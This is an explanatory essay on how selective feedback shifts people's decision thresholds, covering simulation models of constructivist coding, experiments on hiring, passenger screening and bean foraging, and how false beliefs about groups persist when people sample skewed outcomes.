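Each trial begins with a case whose evidence has strength x, and the simulated person says yes if x reaches the threshold. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point, whichever kind of error it is. The person then compares this payoff with the best one available, which is always 1. The shortfall is therefore 0 after a correct decision and 2 after an error. If there is no shortfall, the threshold stays where it is. After an error, it moves toward the case that caused the trouble:

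change in threshold = (x − threshold) / τ

The parameter τ (tau) sets how slowly the person learns. When τ is 20, the threshold moves a twentieth of the way toward the case after each error.

Suppose an employer with a threshold of 0.5 hires an applicant who scores 1.5 and does badly. If τ is 20, the threshold rises by (1.5 − 0.5) / 20 = 0.05, to 0.55. If the applicant had scored 0.6, it would have risen by only 0.005. With full feedback, the employer could also learn that a rejected applicant who scored −0.5 would have done well, which would lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.45.

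The simulation program differs slightly from this equation because it also multiplies each correction by a factor that grows with the shortfall and is about 1.8 for an error. With this factor, the bad hire at 1.5 would move the threshold to about 0.59. The factor speeds up learning without changing its direction, and the calculations below include it.

### Two pushes that balance

With full feedback, false positives raise the threshold and false negatives lower it. As the threshold rises, false positives become rarer and false negatives more common, until the two effects cancel out. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation with a d' of 1 and a base rate of 50 percent, the threshold started far too low, at −2, and settled near the best value, 0.5.

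Something similar happens in animals. In *Decision Criterion Dynamics in Animals Performing an Auditory Detection Task*, Mill, Alves-Pinto and Sumner (2014) trained five ferrets to report whether they could hear a tone in noise by licking one of two spouts, which gave water for correct answers. After a false alarm the ferrets were more likely to answer no on the next trial, and after a miss they were more likely to answer yes. In the simplest model that accounted for the data, the latest outcome shifted the threshold away from a fixed resting value, and earlier outcomes had no lasting effect. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, the threshold has no resting value to return to, so corrections accumulate.

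The best threshold for accuracy is the point at which a case is as likely to be suitable as unsuitable, because a yes and a no are then equally good bets. If b is the base rate, the odds that a case of strength x is suitable are

odds = (b / (1 − b)) × e^(d'x − d'²/2)

Setting the odds to 1 and solving for x gives the formula introduced earlier for the best threshold, d'/2 + ln((1 − b)/b) / d'.

*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) gives the same result without the first term, because it measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages.

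The two pushes don't always balance at this threshold. When the base rate is 20 percent and d' is 1, the formula gives 1.89, but the pushes balance at about 0.94. An employer who settled there would hire 24 percent of applicants instead of 6 percent and be right 77 percent of the time instead of 81. Ghaffarzadegan describes full feedback as leading people to the best threshold, but the example given has a base rate of 50 percent, where symmetry guarantees this result.

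This may make the simulation more realistic. In *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024) note that people often move their threshold too little when one category is more common than the other. They also note that models which learn from errors can produce probability matching, in which people say yes about as often as the target category occurs. Researchers have seen probability matching in people who get feedback, and the employer who hires 24 percent when 20 percent are suitable comes close to it.

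### When rejections bring no news

With selective feedback, nothing changes after a hire. After a rejection, the simulated employer has to supply the missing outcome, and p now serves as the weight given to the possibility that the rejected applicant was suitable. The rejection then seems to have earned

perceived payoff = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

The shortfall is 2p. Taken literally, the correction rule would treat any shortfall above zero as a full error, so an employer with the slightest doubt about a rejection would react as if it were certainly a mistake. The program scales the correction to avoid this. If p is 0.1 and τ is 20, rejecting an applicant who scored one point below the threshold lowers the threshold by 0.01. A bad hire who scored one point above raises it by about 0.09, so about nine such rejections offset one such hire.

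If p is 0, the employer is certain that every rejection was correct, so rejections don't move the threshold. Good hires don't move it either. Only bad hires do, and since every hire scored at or above the threshold, they can only raise it. Ghaffarzadegan writes that this continues "until no noise is perceived", where noise means cases outside the target category. Strictly speaking, the threshold never stops rising, because a bell curve has no upper end and a few unsuitable applicants will score above any threshold. It rises more slowly as bad hires become rarer.

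Koß and colleagues look for the resting point of such models by finding the threshold at which the average correction is zero. No such threshold exists when p is 0, so the simulation's prediction depends on when training stops. If d' is 1, τ is 20 and the threshold starts at 0.5, it takes about 90 decisions on average to reach 1.0, a little over 300 to reach 1.5, and about 1,000 to reach 2.0. If τ is 100, each of these takes five times as long. After 240 decisions, the length of training in the 2007 experiment, the fast learner (τ = 20) would be selecting about 22 percent of cases and the slow learner (τ = 100) about 39 percent. Slow learning is an advantage here because the feedback is only misleading.

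A small change to the model would stop the climb. Koß and colleagues describe an earlier model with a leak, which pulls the threshold part of the way back to a neutral value after every trial. An employer who never doubted a rejection would still become too strict, but the threshold would settle at some level. The ferrets' thresholds returned to their neutral value so quickly that a long climb would have been impossible. It is an open question whether people's thresholds leak in this way when they learn from selective feedback.

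Doubt also stops the threshold's climb, because for any p above 0, rejections pull the threshold down, and the pull gets stronger as the threshold rises and rejections become more frequent. An employer with a p of 1 treats every rejection as a mistake. With a d' of 1, this employer settles at a threshold of about −0.1 and hires about 69 percent of applicants. Visible bad hires keep this employer from becoming more lenient, whereas the employer with a p of 0 sees nothing that could correct being too strict.

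In this simulation a correct rejection has no effect, so an employer who stores every rejected applicant as unsuitable behaves exactly like one who forgets them all. Setting p to 0 is supposed to represent constructivist coding, but a good fit with that value can't show whether people store rejected applicants as unsuitable or forget them.

The participants in the 2007 experiment became stricter, so visible successes alone can't have driven their thresholds. Koß and colleagues think it more plausible that animals learn from rewarded choices than from mistakes, but if people learned only from visible successes, each good hire would make them readier to say yes, and selective feedback would lower the threshold.

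### Fitting the 33 percent

To find which settings could reproduce the 2007 result, Ghaffarzadegan ran 2,000 simulations with a τ of 20 and another 2,000 with a τ of 100, varying d' and p. A simulation counted as a success if the selection rate ended up between 30 and 36 percent. Many combinations succeeded. Three serve as examples, ranging from a skilled person who never doubts a rejection (A) to someone who can barely tell the categories apart and has some doubts (C).

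The last two columns of the table are calculated from the model. One gives the share of rejections that are truly positive when the threshold is midway, and the other gives the p that would keep the threshold there.

| Example | d' | τ | p in the fit | Truly positive rejections | p that avoids bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 30 | 0 | 23% | 0.12 |
| B | 0.5 | 20 | 0.10 | 40% | 0.32 |
| C | 0.25 | 10 | 0.15 | 45% | 0.39 |

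In the earlier example of 100 applicants, where d' was 1, about 31 percent of the rejected applicants were suitable. The fitted values of p, between 0 and 0.15, are all less than half of that, and each is well below the true share for its own d'. Ghaffarzadegan concludes that people underestimate how many of their rejections are mistakes.

The true share of rejected applicants who are suitable is somewhat too high a standard for p, because the simulated person applies the same p to every rejection. Hopeless applicants are much less likely to be suitable than borderline ones, yet they pull the threshold down the most because they are furthest from it. An employer with a d' of 1 who used the true share, 0.31, would end up too lenient and hire about 56 percent of applicants. The p that avoids bias is about 0.2. The people in all three examples doubt their rejections too little even by this lower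 standard.

The fit is weak evidence for the model. Ghaffarzadegan had one result to match, the final selection rate, and could adjust d', p and τ to match it, so it is not surprising that some combinations worked. The starting threshold also matters when p is 0, because a person who starts out very lenient spends much of the training getting back to the midpoint. Ghaffarzadegan acknowledges that final results alone leave too many possible solutions to estimate the parameters properly.

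Accuracy in the test could narrow down the three examples. With the threshold midway, a person with the d' of example A would be right 77 percent of the time, against 60 percent in B and 55 percent in C. Moving from a selection rate of 50 percent to one of 33 percent lowers accuracy by between three and four percentage points in A, about one point in B, and only half a point in C. The finding in *Constructivist Coding* that performance was not impaired fits B and C best, because the evidence there is so poor that the position of the threshold hardly matters. But a person in C does little better than chance, which seems a poor result after 240 companies with four informative cues.

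Longer training would make the difference between A and B clearer. Starting from the midpoint, a person with the settings in A would select about 34 percent of cases after 240 decisions, but only about 20 percent after 1,000. A person with the settings in B would select about 34 percent after 240 decisions and stay there, because even a p of 0.1 lowers the threshold enough to keep it near 0.7. The two people would get about the same result on a single test after 240 decisions, even though the first is still getting stricter.

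Ghaffarzadegan later saw the endless decline in the selection rate as a fault in the constructivist account. In a 2011 note in the newsletter of the Brunswik Society, a group of researchers who study judgment under uncertainty, Ghaffarzadegan describes a paper written with Thomas Stewart. They argued that the constructivist coding hypothesis imposes this decline, and they proposed an extension to overcome it. The objection seems arithmetically right to me, at least for the version with a p of 0, because an employer with decades of experience would hire almost nobody.

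### A small loss of accuracy and many more misses

A threshold that is too high can do a lot of harm before overall accuracy drops noticeably. The table shows what happens as an employer's threshold rises above its best position, assuming a base rate of 50 percent and a d' of 1. That d' is only illustrative, since nobody knows the true value for the participants in the company experiment.

| Threshold | Selection rate | Correct decisions | Suitable applicants missed | Hires who do well |
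|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 33% | 67% | 50% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 62% | 69% | 82% |
| 2.0 | 9% | 57% | 84% | 87% |

Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers the selection rate by about as much as in the company experiment. Accuracy falls by only two percentage points, but the share of suitable applicants the employer rejects rises from 31 to 50 percent. Beyond 1.0, each step lowers accuracy by about five points, because most of the newly rejected applicants are suitable.

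Maniscalco and colleagues insist that a threshold can be optimal only for a particular goal. If missing a suitable applicant is k times as bad as hiring an unsuitable one, the formula becomes

best threshold = d'/2 + ln((1 − b)/(kb)) / d'

When k is 2, the best threshold in this example is about −0.2. If each miss counts as two errors, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 raises the total from about 46 to 58 per 100 applicants, while the unweighted count rises only from 31 to 33. If a bad hire is twice as bad as a miss, k is 0.5 and the best threshold is about 1.2. The same move then brings the employer closer to the best threshold, although the threshold of an employer who never doubted a rejection would eventually rise above 1.2.

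## Hiring and passenger-screening experiments with different base rates

Half the companies in the 2007 experiment were profitable, and Ghaffarzadegan's simulation kept the same base rate. Thomas Stewart, Jeryl Mumpower and James Holzworth wanted to study other base rates. They described their plans in the Brunswik Society's *Newsletter 2005, Volume 20* (2005) as they began to collect data. Their examples include deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics for a child's suspected ear infection, evacuate an area before a hurricane, or remove a child from home. They planned to vary how common the target cases are, how uncertain the evidence is, and how serious each kind of error is. Their first paper covered base rates, and a second, published in 2018, covered uncertainty.

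### Hiring when suitable applicants are rare or common

In the first experiment, Stewart and colleagues gave participants a task that represented hiring and similar decisions, with several cues for each case and a base rate of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. At 0.5 and 0.8, people with selective feedback made fewer positive decisions than people with full feedback, so the effect in the company experiment also occurred in a different task and at a base rate other than 50 percent. At 0.2, the selective group reached about the same selection rate as the full-feedback group but took longer. Performance was best with full feedback, though the difference was small after 300 learning trials.

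Stewart and colleagues also report results for "partial" feedback, which must differ from "conditional" (selective) feedback and presumably showed the outcome on only some trials, regardless of the participant's decision. At base rates of 0.5 and 0.8, partial feedback was nearly as good as full feedback, while conditional feedback led to a systematically lower rate of positive decisions.

If so, it is a valuable control. If missing outcomes made people cautious simply because they knew less, partial feedback should also have lowered the selection rate. It had little effect at the two higher base rates, so the drop in selection seems to come specifically from losing the outcomes of rejected cases.

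At a base rate of 0.2, partial feedback did worse. Participants learned slowly and still seemed to be learning after 500 trials, possibly because they saw too few suitable applicants. If partial feedback covered a random half of 300 trials, participants would see 150 outcomes, about 30 of them from suitable applicants. An employer with selective feedback who hired 24 percent of applicants, with a d' of 1, would see only about 73 outcomes, but 31 of them would be from suitable applicants. Selective feedback is biased, but when the target category is rare, a larger share of the feedback comes from that category than under partial feedback.

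### Passenger screening with clearer and poorer evidence

The second experiment, *Detection and Selection Decisions with Conditional Feedback*, used passenger screening instead of hiring and varied the uncertainty of the task as well as the base rate. Full feedback again produced slightly better decisions than selective feedback. Greater uncertainty worsened every measure of people's judgments of the evidence and their decisions about whom to search. The size of this effect depended on the type of feedback and the base rate.

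At moderate and high base rates, selective feedback lowered the selection rate, as it had in the hiring task. But at the low base rate, now 0.1, participants who received feedback only on the passengers they searched did more searches than participants who received feedback on every passenger.

This is a bigger problem for constructivist coding than the missing effect at 0.2, because people who store every passenger they don't search as harmless should, if anything, search too few.

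### Why a low base rate can hide the bias

How much harm it does to store rejected cases as negative depends on how many of them really are negative. The table assumes a d' of 1 and a person who says yes about as often as the target category occurs, as people roughly tend to do when they get feedback.

| Base rate | Rejected cases that are really members | Constructivist estimate of the base rate |
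|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 3% |
| 20% | 14% | 9% |
| 50% | 31% | 35% |
| 80% | 54% | 69% |

When a tenth of the passengers are dangerous, someone who assumes that every unsearched passenger was harmless forms false memories of 7 percent of them. When four fifths of the applicants are suitable, assuming that every rejected applicant was unsuitable produces false memories of more than half of those rejected.

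However, this explanation is incomplete. The constructivist estimate is 11 points too low at base rates of both 20 and 80 percent. The error is proportionally much worse at 20 percent, where the person believes that members are less than half as common as they are. A person can therefore be right about most rejections and still be badly mistaken about the base rate.

The effect might also not show up because the selection rate has little room to fall. If employers set the best threshold given their beliefs, a constructivist hires 1 percent of applicants instead of 6 at a base rate of 20 percent, 29 instead of 50 at a base rate of 50 percent, and 85 instead of 94 at a base rate of 80 percent. A drop of five points is easy to miss in an experiment, especially if people differ in caution as much as they seem to have in the company task. But if someone hires a fifth of the applicants, as in the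 table, the rate can fall further, so a strong constructivist bias ought to be visible even at a base rate of 20 percent.

None of this can produce a reversal, because a person who counts every rejection as negative can undercount the members of the target category but never overcount them. As rejections become more reliable, the undercount shrinks, and the selective group's selection rate should approach that of the full-feedback group without passing it. Explaining why people searched more at 0.1 requires something that lowers the threshold.

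The slow learning at a base rate of 0.2 raises the same difficulty. Suppose new employers start with a threshold of 0.5, which would be right if half the applicants were suitable, and see 100 applicants of whom only 20 are. They hire about 38, and about 14 of those do well. An employer with full feedback puts the base rate at 20 percent. A constructivist puts it at 14 percent and should become strict sooner than the employer with full feedback. A positivist puts it at 36 percent and would become strict more slowly, which is closer to what happened. The selective group may also have needed more trials to learn the cues, since they saw fewer outcomes.

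### An extension for high base rates

Ghaffarzadegan and Stewart addressed high base rates in a 2011 paper in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Learning, Memory and Cognition*. According to Ghaffarzadegan in that year's Brunswik Society newsletter, they objected to the endless decline in the selection rate and argued that constructivist coding exaggerates the bias when the base rate is high. Their extension was meant to correct both problems.

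Ghaffarzadegan's earlier simulation shows that the exaggeration can be serious. It models an employer for whom 80 percent of applicants are suitable, with a d' of 1 and a fast learning rate (a τ of 20). With full feedback, the employer settles on a threshold at which it hires 76 percent of applicants. If the employer then stops receiving feedback on rejections and assumes that every rejection was correct, the selection rate falls to about 44 percent after 300 more decisions and about 24 percent after 1,000.

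The simplest way to stop the decline is to make the simulated employer slightly suspect that some rejections were mistakes, by setting p above 0. With p at 0.1, the same employer settles at a selection rate of 59 percent. This is still well below 76 percent, but the bias is stable and its size is believable.

A change like this lets people fill in missing outcomes without being certain of them. It also fits ordinary experience better, since few employers who reject most of a strong pool of applicants would believe they had never turned away anyone good.

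### Overconfidence about rejections

Stewart and colleagues ran simulations of their own and suggest that their results may reflect overconfidence when people get no feedback. People are overconfident in this sense if they underestimate how many of their rejections were wrong, even if they don't treat every rejection as correct.

The next table gives the selection rate at which the threshold settles if people doubt their rejections by the same small amount at every base rate. The values come from Ghaffarzadegan's simulation with a d' of 1 and a p of 0.1.

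| Base rate | Full feedback | Selective feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 23% |
| 20% | 24% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 80% | 76% | 59% |

In the two experiments, selective feedback lowers the selection rate at base rates of 50 and 80 percent, makes little difference at 20 percent, and raises it at 10 percent. This happens because people suspect that a fixed share of their rejections are mistakes, whatever the base rate. Someone who suspects one rejection in ten is badly overconfident when half the rejections are mistakes, but too worried when only 7 percent are. Rejections are also very frequent at a low base rate, so many small doubts add up.

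The same settings also produce slow learning at a base rate of 20 percent. Starting from a threshold of 0.5, the simulated employer becomes strict about a fifth more slowly with selective feedback than with full feedback. An employer with no doubts would become strict about a third faster, which is the opposite of what Stewart and colleagues found.

The match is striking, but it depends on the parameter values. The value of p comes from the middle of the range that fitted the company experiment, and a slightly different value changes the results. With a p of 0.05, the two kinds of feedback give almost the same selection rate at a base rate of 10 percent, and selective feedback gives the lower selection rate at a base rate of 20 percent (20 percent against 24). The quality of the evidence also matters. With a d' of 2 and a p of 0.1, the employer at a base rate of 50 percent settles at a selection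 rate of 54 percent, so even the usual conservative bias disappears. The screening experiment found that uncertainty changed the effects of feedback and base rate. The simulation predicts some such interaction, but this is a weak test because almost any account would predict one.

People also have no obvious reason to keep the same doubt at every base rate. An employer who finds that nearly all hires do well might reasonably suspect that many rejected applicants would have done well too. Someone who searches 20 passengers and finds nothing has reason to trust the decision not to search the others. If people adjusted their doubts in this way, the bias would be smaller at every base rate and might not reverse.

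### Trying to be right as often as possible

*Detection and Selection Decisions with Conditional Feedback* also considers accuracy maximization, in which people choose the threshold that makes the most decisions correct. Holzworth and his colleagues found partial support for both accuracy maximization and constructivist coding at moderate and high base rates, but neither held at the low base rate.

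Accuracy maximization would not explain the passenger-screening results. If a tenth of the passengers are dangerous and d' is 1, the most accurate policy is to search fewer than one passenger in 100. This makes 90.1 percent of decisions correct, compared with 90 percent for searching nobody. The most accurate policy would search about 6 passengers in 100 if d' were 2, and practically none if d' were 0.5. Participants who cared only about accuracy should therefore have almost stopped searching, but those with selective feedback searched more than the others.

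The goal alone doesn't explain the results at higher base rates either. The most accurate threshold is the same whether or not anyone sees the outcomes, so two groups with the same skill and goal should select at the same rate. Selective feedback can affect that rate only by changing what people believe or what they count as success.

An employer who tries to raise the percentage of hires who do well will keep getting stricter. If the employer instead tries to maximize good hires minus bad hires, they will hire anyone who is more likely to do well than badly, because each such hire raises the total on average. This rule also makes the most decisions correct, and the employer can calculate the total without knowing anything about the people who were rejected.

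But to find the best total, the employer has to try different thresholds and compare the results. In the same Brunswik Society newsletter, April Roggio, whose dissertation grew out of this research program, describes a model that combines error correction with "hill climbing", in which a person keeps moving the threshold in whichever direction has been improving the results. The model matched experimental data well and could find the best threshold in an uncertain environment. Roggio applied it to the rise in caesarean deliveries, where doctors also have to decide case by case whether to act. With selective feedback, the result depends on which of the two scores the person is trying to raise.

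### Saying yes in order to find out

Holzworth and his colleagues describe the higher selection rate at the 0.1 base rate as a more exploratory strategy. Only the selective group has a reason to search people who are probably harmless, because only they have to search a passenger to find out whether that passenger is harmless.

The incentive to explore is strongest when the target category is rare. At a base rate of 0.1 and a d' of 1, a screener who followed the most accurate policy would search only two or three passengers in 300 trials and could hardly learn what a dangerous passenger looks like. At a base rate of 0.8, a participant who says yes four times in five already sees most of the outcomes. Exploration can therefore raise the selection rate at 0.1 while doing little at the higher base rates, where the conservative bias would outweigh it. At 0.2 the two effects might roughly cancel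 out.

Exploration also reduces accuracy at first. If ten passengers each have a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, letting them all through is correct nine times on average, while searching them all is correct once. Accepting more errors early in training makes sense if the knowledge will be useful later. Einhorn and Hogarth doubted that people would accept errors to gain information, and the screening results may be a counterexample. But laboratory participants risk much less than an employer who hires a doubtful applicant.

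The 2007 results give a reason not to expect too much of exploration. Ghaffarzadegan's 2008 paper describes "second loop learning", in which people question their threshold and test others, and so could find out how many of their rejections were mistakes. The participants in the company experiment still selected too few companies, so if they explored, they didn't do it often enough or learn enough from it. Half of those companies were profitable, and the incentive to explore was weaker than it would have been with a rare target.

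A higher selection rate does not show that participants meant to explore. They may start out expecting a fairly even mix of the two categories, and then have to learn that dangerous passengers are rare. In the hiring task, the selective-feedback group was slower to adjust to a base rate of 0.2. A base rate of 0.1 would require a larger adjustment, and a group still lowering its selection rate would look as if it were exploring. Participants may also feel uneasy about saying no almost every time. Full feedback repeatedly shows them that they were right to say no, but selective feedback doesn't, so they may occasionally say yes to balance their answers.

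Experimenters could separate some of these possibilities by stopping all feedback. People who were exploring should then immediately become stricter, while people who overestimate the number of dangerous passengers should keep searching too many. Experimenters could also compare which passengers people search. A person whose threshold is too low searches the next most suspicious ones, while an explorer would also search unfamiliar types, including some who look harmless.

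Holzworth and his colleagues conclude that there may be "no single unifying explanation" for the effects of the base rate, which seems a fair reading of their results. Constructivist coding explains the lower selection rates but not the reversal. Exploration can explain the reversal, but alone it would raise the selection rate in every condition. A fixed, small doubt about rejections could in principle explain both effects, though only for some combinations of doubt and evidence, and a mixture of caution and curiosity would explain them just as well.

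These explanations predict very different behavior at base rates much lower than 0.1. At a base rate of 0.1, 20 random searches find two dangerous passengers on average, which is enough to keep a curious person interested. If one passenger in 10,000 is dangerous, 1,000 random searches have only about a 10 percent chance of finding any. Someone searching out of curiosity would probably see only false alarms and stop, while someone with a fixed doubt about every rejection would keep searching far too many people.

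## A recruitment experiment on how false beliefs survive experience

The passenger-screening participants may have searched extra passengers to learn, but nobody had asked them to. In *Living and Learning*, Elwin (2013) compared people trying to perform well with people trying to learn. In two experiments with selective feedback, participants acted as recruitment officers and chose among job applicants. Some participants had false beliefs about which applicants would be suitable.

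According to the abstract, participants who had to perform well hired fewer applicants and kept their false beliefs. Those whose task was to learn hired more, saw a more representative set of people, and corrected their beliefs. Participants also assumed that the applicants they rejected were unsuitable, so those who hired fewer people came to believe that fewer applicants were suitable.

Elwin's explanation is that people respond to the outcomes they see but cannot adjust for how those outcomes were selected, even when they did the selecting themselves.

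### From a false belief to apparent confirmation

An invented example shows how this can happen. An employer has 100 applicants, 50 from East College and 50 from West College. Half of each group are suitable, but the employer has heard that East graduates are better and has no other useful information. Trying to perform well, the employer hires 20 people from East and only 4 from West. Half of the hires from each college do well. The employer now has 12 good employees, 10 of them from East.

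The employer's belief determined whom they hired, and those hires then supplied the evidence for the belief. *In Decisions from Experience What You See Is Up to Your Sampling* (2023) describes the same pattern in decisions from experience generally, where people's actions affect what they see, which in turn affects how they act.

The outcomes the employer saw were accurate and could have corrected the false belief, since half of the East hires failed, the same proportion as the West hires. But people tend to remember counts rather than proportions, as Einhorn and Hogarth noted, and ten good East graduates make a stronger impression than two from West. Four hires are also too few to judge West graduates by. Even if half of all West graduates are suitable, there is about a 31 percent chance that no more than one of the four does well, which would seem to prove the employer right.

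Suppose the same employer had set out to learn, and hired 40 people from East and 30 from West.

| | Hiring to perform | Hiring to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hired from East | 20 | 40 |
| Hired from West | 4 | 30 |
| Good hires from East | 10 | 20 |
| Good hires from West | 2 | 15 |
| East's share of the good hires | 83% | 57% |

The sample still leans toward East, but far less, and an employer with 15 good West graduates on staff would find it much harder to keep believing that West is a poor college.

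### What the employer adds to the sample

So far the employer has learned only from people who were hired. Constructivist coding, in which people who see no outcome store the one they expected, makes the false belief much harder to correct.

The employer who hired to perform rejected 30 East graduates and 46 West graduates. If the employer remembers them all as unsuitable, 10 of the 50 East applicants seem to have been good (20 percent) but only 2 of the 50 West applicants (4 percent), so East looks five times as good as West. Comparing proportions no longer helps, because the invented outcomes distort them too. If the employer who hired to learn also remembers every rejected applicant as unsuitable, the figures are 40 percent for East and 30 percent for West, which are wrong but much closer to the truth.

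The skewed sample and the invented outcomes cause different errors. An employer who forgot every rejected applicant would still have a staff of mostly East graduates. An employer who hired 12 people from each college would have a balanced sample, but if they counted every rejection as correct, they would badly underrate both colleges, concluding that only 12 percent of each group were suitable.

Counting rejections as correct also makes the employer's decisions look more accurate than they are. *Why don't they learn*, a commentary on managers' persistent preference for poor selection methods, suggests that managers probably assume their rejections were right, so many of their decisions appear correct to them. In the example, the employer who hired to perform would claim 88 correct decisions out of 100 and the employer who hired to learn only 65, although each was right 50 times. This is a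 suggestion about managers, not a finding, but Elwin's participants did make the same assumption.

### How the selection rate becomes the believed base rate

Suppose an employer hires the 20 most promising of 100 applicants and all 20 do well. If the employer assumes that the other 80 were unsuitable, the employer will estimate the base rate of suitable applicants at 20 percent, which is the selection rate. If the employer had hired 40 from the same pool and all 40 had done well, the estimate would have been 40 percent, because it only reflects the number of people hired.

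When some hires fail, the believed base rate is the selection rate multiplied by the share of hires who do well. In the next table, half the applicants are again suitable and the employer has a d' of 1.

| Selection rate | Hires who do well | Believed base rate if every rejection counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 54% | 49% |
| 67% | 63% | 42% |
| 50% | 69% | 35% |
| 33% | 76% | 25% |
| 19% | 82% | 15% |
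| 9% | 87% | 8% |

The strictest employer would conclude that good applicants are very rare, and also that they themselves have a gift for spotting them.

The middle column shows what a positivist, who ignores rejected applicants, would believe about the whole pool. It rises as the employer gets stricter, while the last column falls. The two accounts of memory therefore make opposite predictions about people who hire few applicants, and Elwin's participants responded as constructivist coding predicts. This is better evidence than the selection rates in the company experiment, because raising the threshold after each bad hire would not by itself give anyone a reason to think that good applicants were rare.

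The positivist's estimate of the pool rises with strictness only if the employer has some skill at choosing applicants. If a false belief led participants to prefer applicants who were worse than average, hiring fewer people could have lowered the success rate among the hires, and therefore the positivist's estimate.

Pessimism could also cause strict hiring, since people who think suitable applicants are rare will hire few of them. This would be a serious objection if the only evidence were that strict participants were pessimistic. But the goal of the task changed how many applicants the participants hired, and it is hard to see why wanting to perform well would by itself make anyone think less of the applicants.

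It is less clear when the participants filled in the missing outcomes. They may have stored each rejected applicant as unsuitable when they made the decision. Or they may have stored nothing and reasoned, when they came to judge the whole pool, that most applicants must have been unsuitable because they had turned most of them down. Both processes lead to the same estimate, but only in the first would resembling a rejected applicant count against the next one.

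### The sample or the state of mind

Besides hiring more applicants, people who are trying to learn may pay closer attention, keep count, or hold their beliefs less firmly. Any of these could help correct a false belief, so the difference in results between the two goals does not by itself prove that the larger sample was the cause.

In the first of two experiments in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022), participants visited a fictional city and dealt 40 times with a business partner from one of four invented groups. They earned a point, worth one cent, whenever the partner helped. All four groups helped 90 percent of the time, but participants did not know this. Those who chose their own partners picked one favorite group about half the time. They later estimated that this group would help 86 times in 100 and that the group they had chosen least would help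 only 42 times. Participants who met partners at random gave much more even estimates, from 93 down to 76.

In the second experiment, with 2,005 people, some participants made no choices. The program instead showed each of them the partners that another participant had chosen, with the same results in the same order. Their estimates ran from 89 for the most frequent group to 54 for the least frequent, compared with 84 to 52 for people who had chosen freely, so those who only watched were, if anything, slightly more biased. The content of the sample was enough to produce the false belief, and making the choices oneself did little to prevent it, as one would expect from Elwin's explanation.

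Some participants in the first experiment read beforehand that one group was warmer and more competent than the others. When the groups were in fact equal, these participants still saw larger differences between them after forty rounds of experience than people who had read nothing.

Unlike in Elwin's task, participants in the game had to pick one of four groups in every round, so passing over a Tufa or a Weki did not mean judging that person unsuitable. The results therefore support the part of Elwin's account about skewed samples, but the experiment did not test internal feedback and cannot show whether strictness lowers the believed base rate.

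Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025) used a later hiring version of the game to test three ways of getting people to hire more widely (*Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*). They paid a bonus for trying neglected groups, made success rarer for every group, or made two of the four groups unavailable most of the time. All three spread the hiring more evenly and weakened the false beliefs, though the effect on beliefs was smaller. The third is the most useful comparison with Elwin's learning task because it widened the sample without asking anyone to learn.

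Making success rarer reduced the perceived differences between groups about twice as much as either of the other methods. When nine hires in ten succeed, a manager has little reason to look beyond the first group that works out. When more hires fail, the manager tries the other groups. A false belief therefore seems most likely to persist when acting on it goes well. For example, an employer who is happy with the East graduates may never discover that West graduates are just as good.

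### Whether it was unreasonable to hire so few

*Costly Exploration* points out that participants who hired to perform can't fairly be called bad learners, because they earned points for successful hires and nothing for accurate beliefs. Maximizing reward is a different goal from learning the truth, and the two can conflict.

Hiring in order to learn can lead to losses. Suppose a good hire gains the employer one point and a bad hire loses one. The employer thinks that 30 percent of West graduates are suitable, but allows a one-in-five chance that the figure is 70 percent. Hiring ten of them as a trial would lose 2.4 points on average. If the higher figure were right, each later West hire would gain 0.4 points on average. After allowing for the chance that ten hires give a misleading result, the expected gain from the trial makes up for the loss only if about 45 more West applicants follow.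 An employer filling a few posts would be right to skip the trial, and so might a participant in an experiment that is about to end.

In the original example, the employer loses nothing by preferring East, since the two colleges are equally good. The preference harms the suitable West graduates who don't get jobs.

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) extends this idea to a whole labor market with a mathematical model. Firms hire one after another and share what they learn about past hires. Each firm is rational and unprejudiced but cares only about its own next hire. Because the same qualifications mean different things in different groups, experience with majority workers does not help a firm judge minority workers. A firm that hired a minority worker would bear the risk alone, while every later firm would share the knowledge. So firms may rationally keep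 hiring only from the majority and never learn that they have underrated the minority. When the groups are equally able, the total loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of hires.

That defense justifies hiring few people, but not what Elwin's participants came to believe about the applicants they rejected. An employer can turn down 76 applicants for good reasons and still remember that their suitability is unknown, without risking any bad hires. Assuming that they were unsuitable does not help the employer perform well either. If another 20 posts opened, an employer who thought that only 12 of the 100 applicants were suitable would see no point in calling back those turned down, although 38 of them would have done the job well.

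## Approach-or-avoid experiments in which people learn the wrong rule

Some of Elwin's recruitment officers began with false beliefs about the applicants. People can also form false beliefs during an experiment, even when every outcome they see is accurate. Psychologists have studied this by asking participants to approach or avoid unfamiliar objects, usually with selective feedback.

### Eating beans to find out which are good

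In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004), students tried to survive in a computer game in which beans were the only food. The beans ranged from circular to oblong and from very few speckles to many. Eating a good bean added 10 units of energy, and eating a bad one took away 10. Good and bad beans came from separate clusters of similar shapes and speckling, so a simple rule such as "avoid speckled beans" did not work. Eighty-eight students encountered each of 36 beans three times, then judged beans as good or bad without feedback.

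In this test the students were right about 77 percent of the bad beans but only 61 percent of the good ones. During the game they had learned to avoid more of the bad beans, but they ate no more of the good ones at the end than at the start. Fazio and colleagues attribute this to the selective feedback, which corrected students who mistook a bad bean for a good one but not those who mistook a good bean for a bad one.

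A threshold that was slightly too high could produce the same figures. The students called about 42 percent of the beans good, although half of them were. If one person had given all these answers, their d' would be about 1 and their threshold about 0.74, compared with a midpoint of 0.5.

In a second experiment, 208 students played for points, and about half of them also saw how each rejected bean would have affected their score. The students who saw this learned the good and bad beans equally well, while those with selective feedback again did much better on the bad ones. Overall, the two groups' answers matched the true values about equally closely, and accuracy had held up similarly in the company experiment. It made no difference whether the instructions were about winning points or not losing them.

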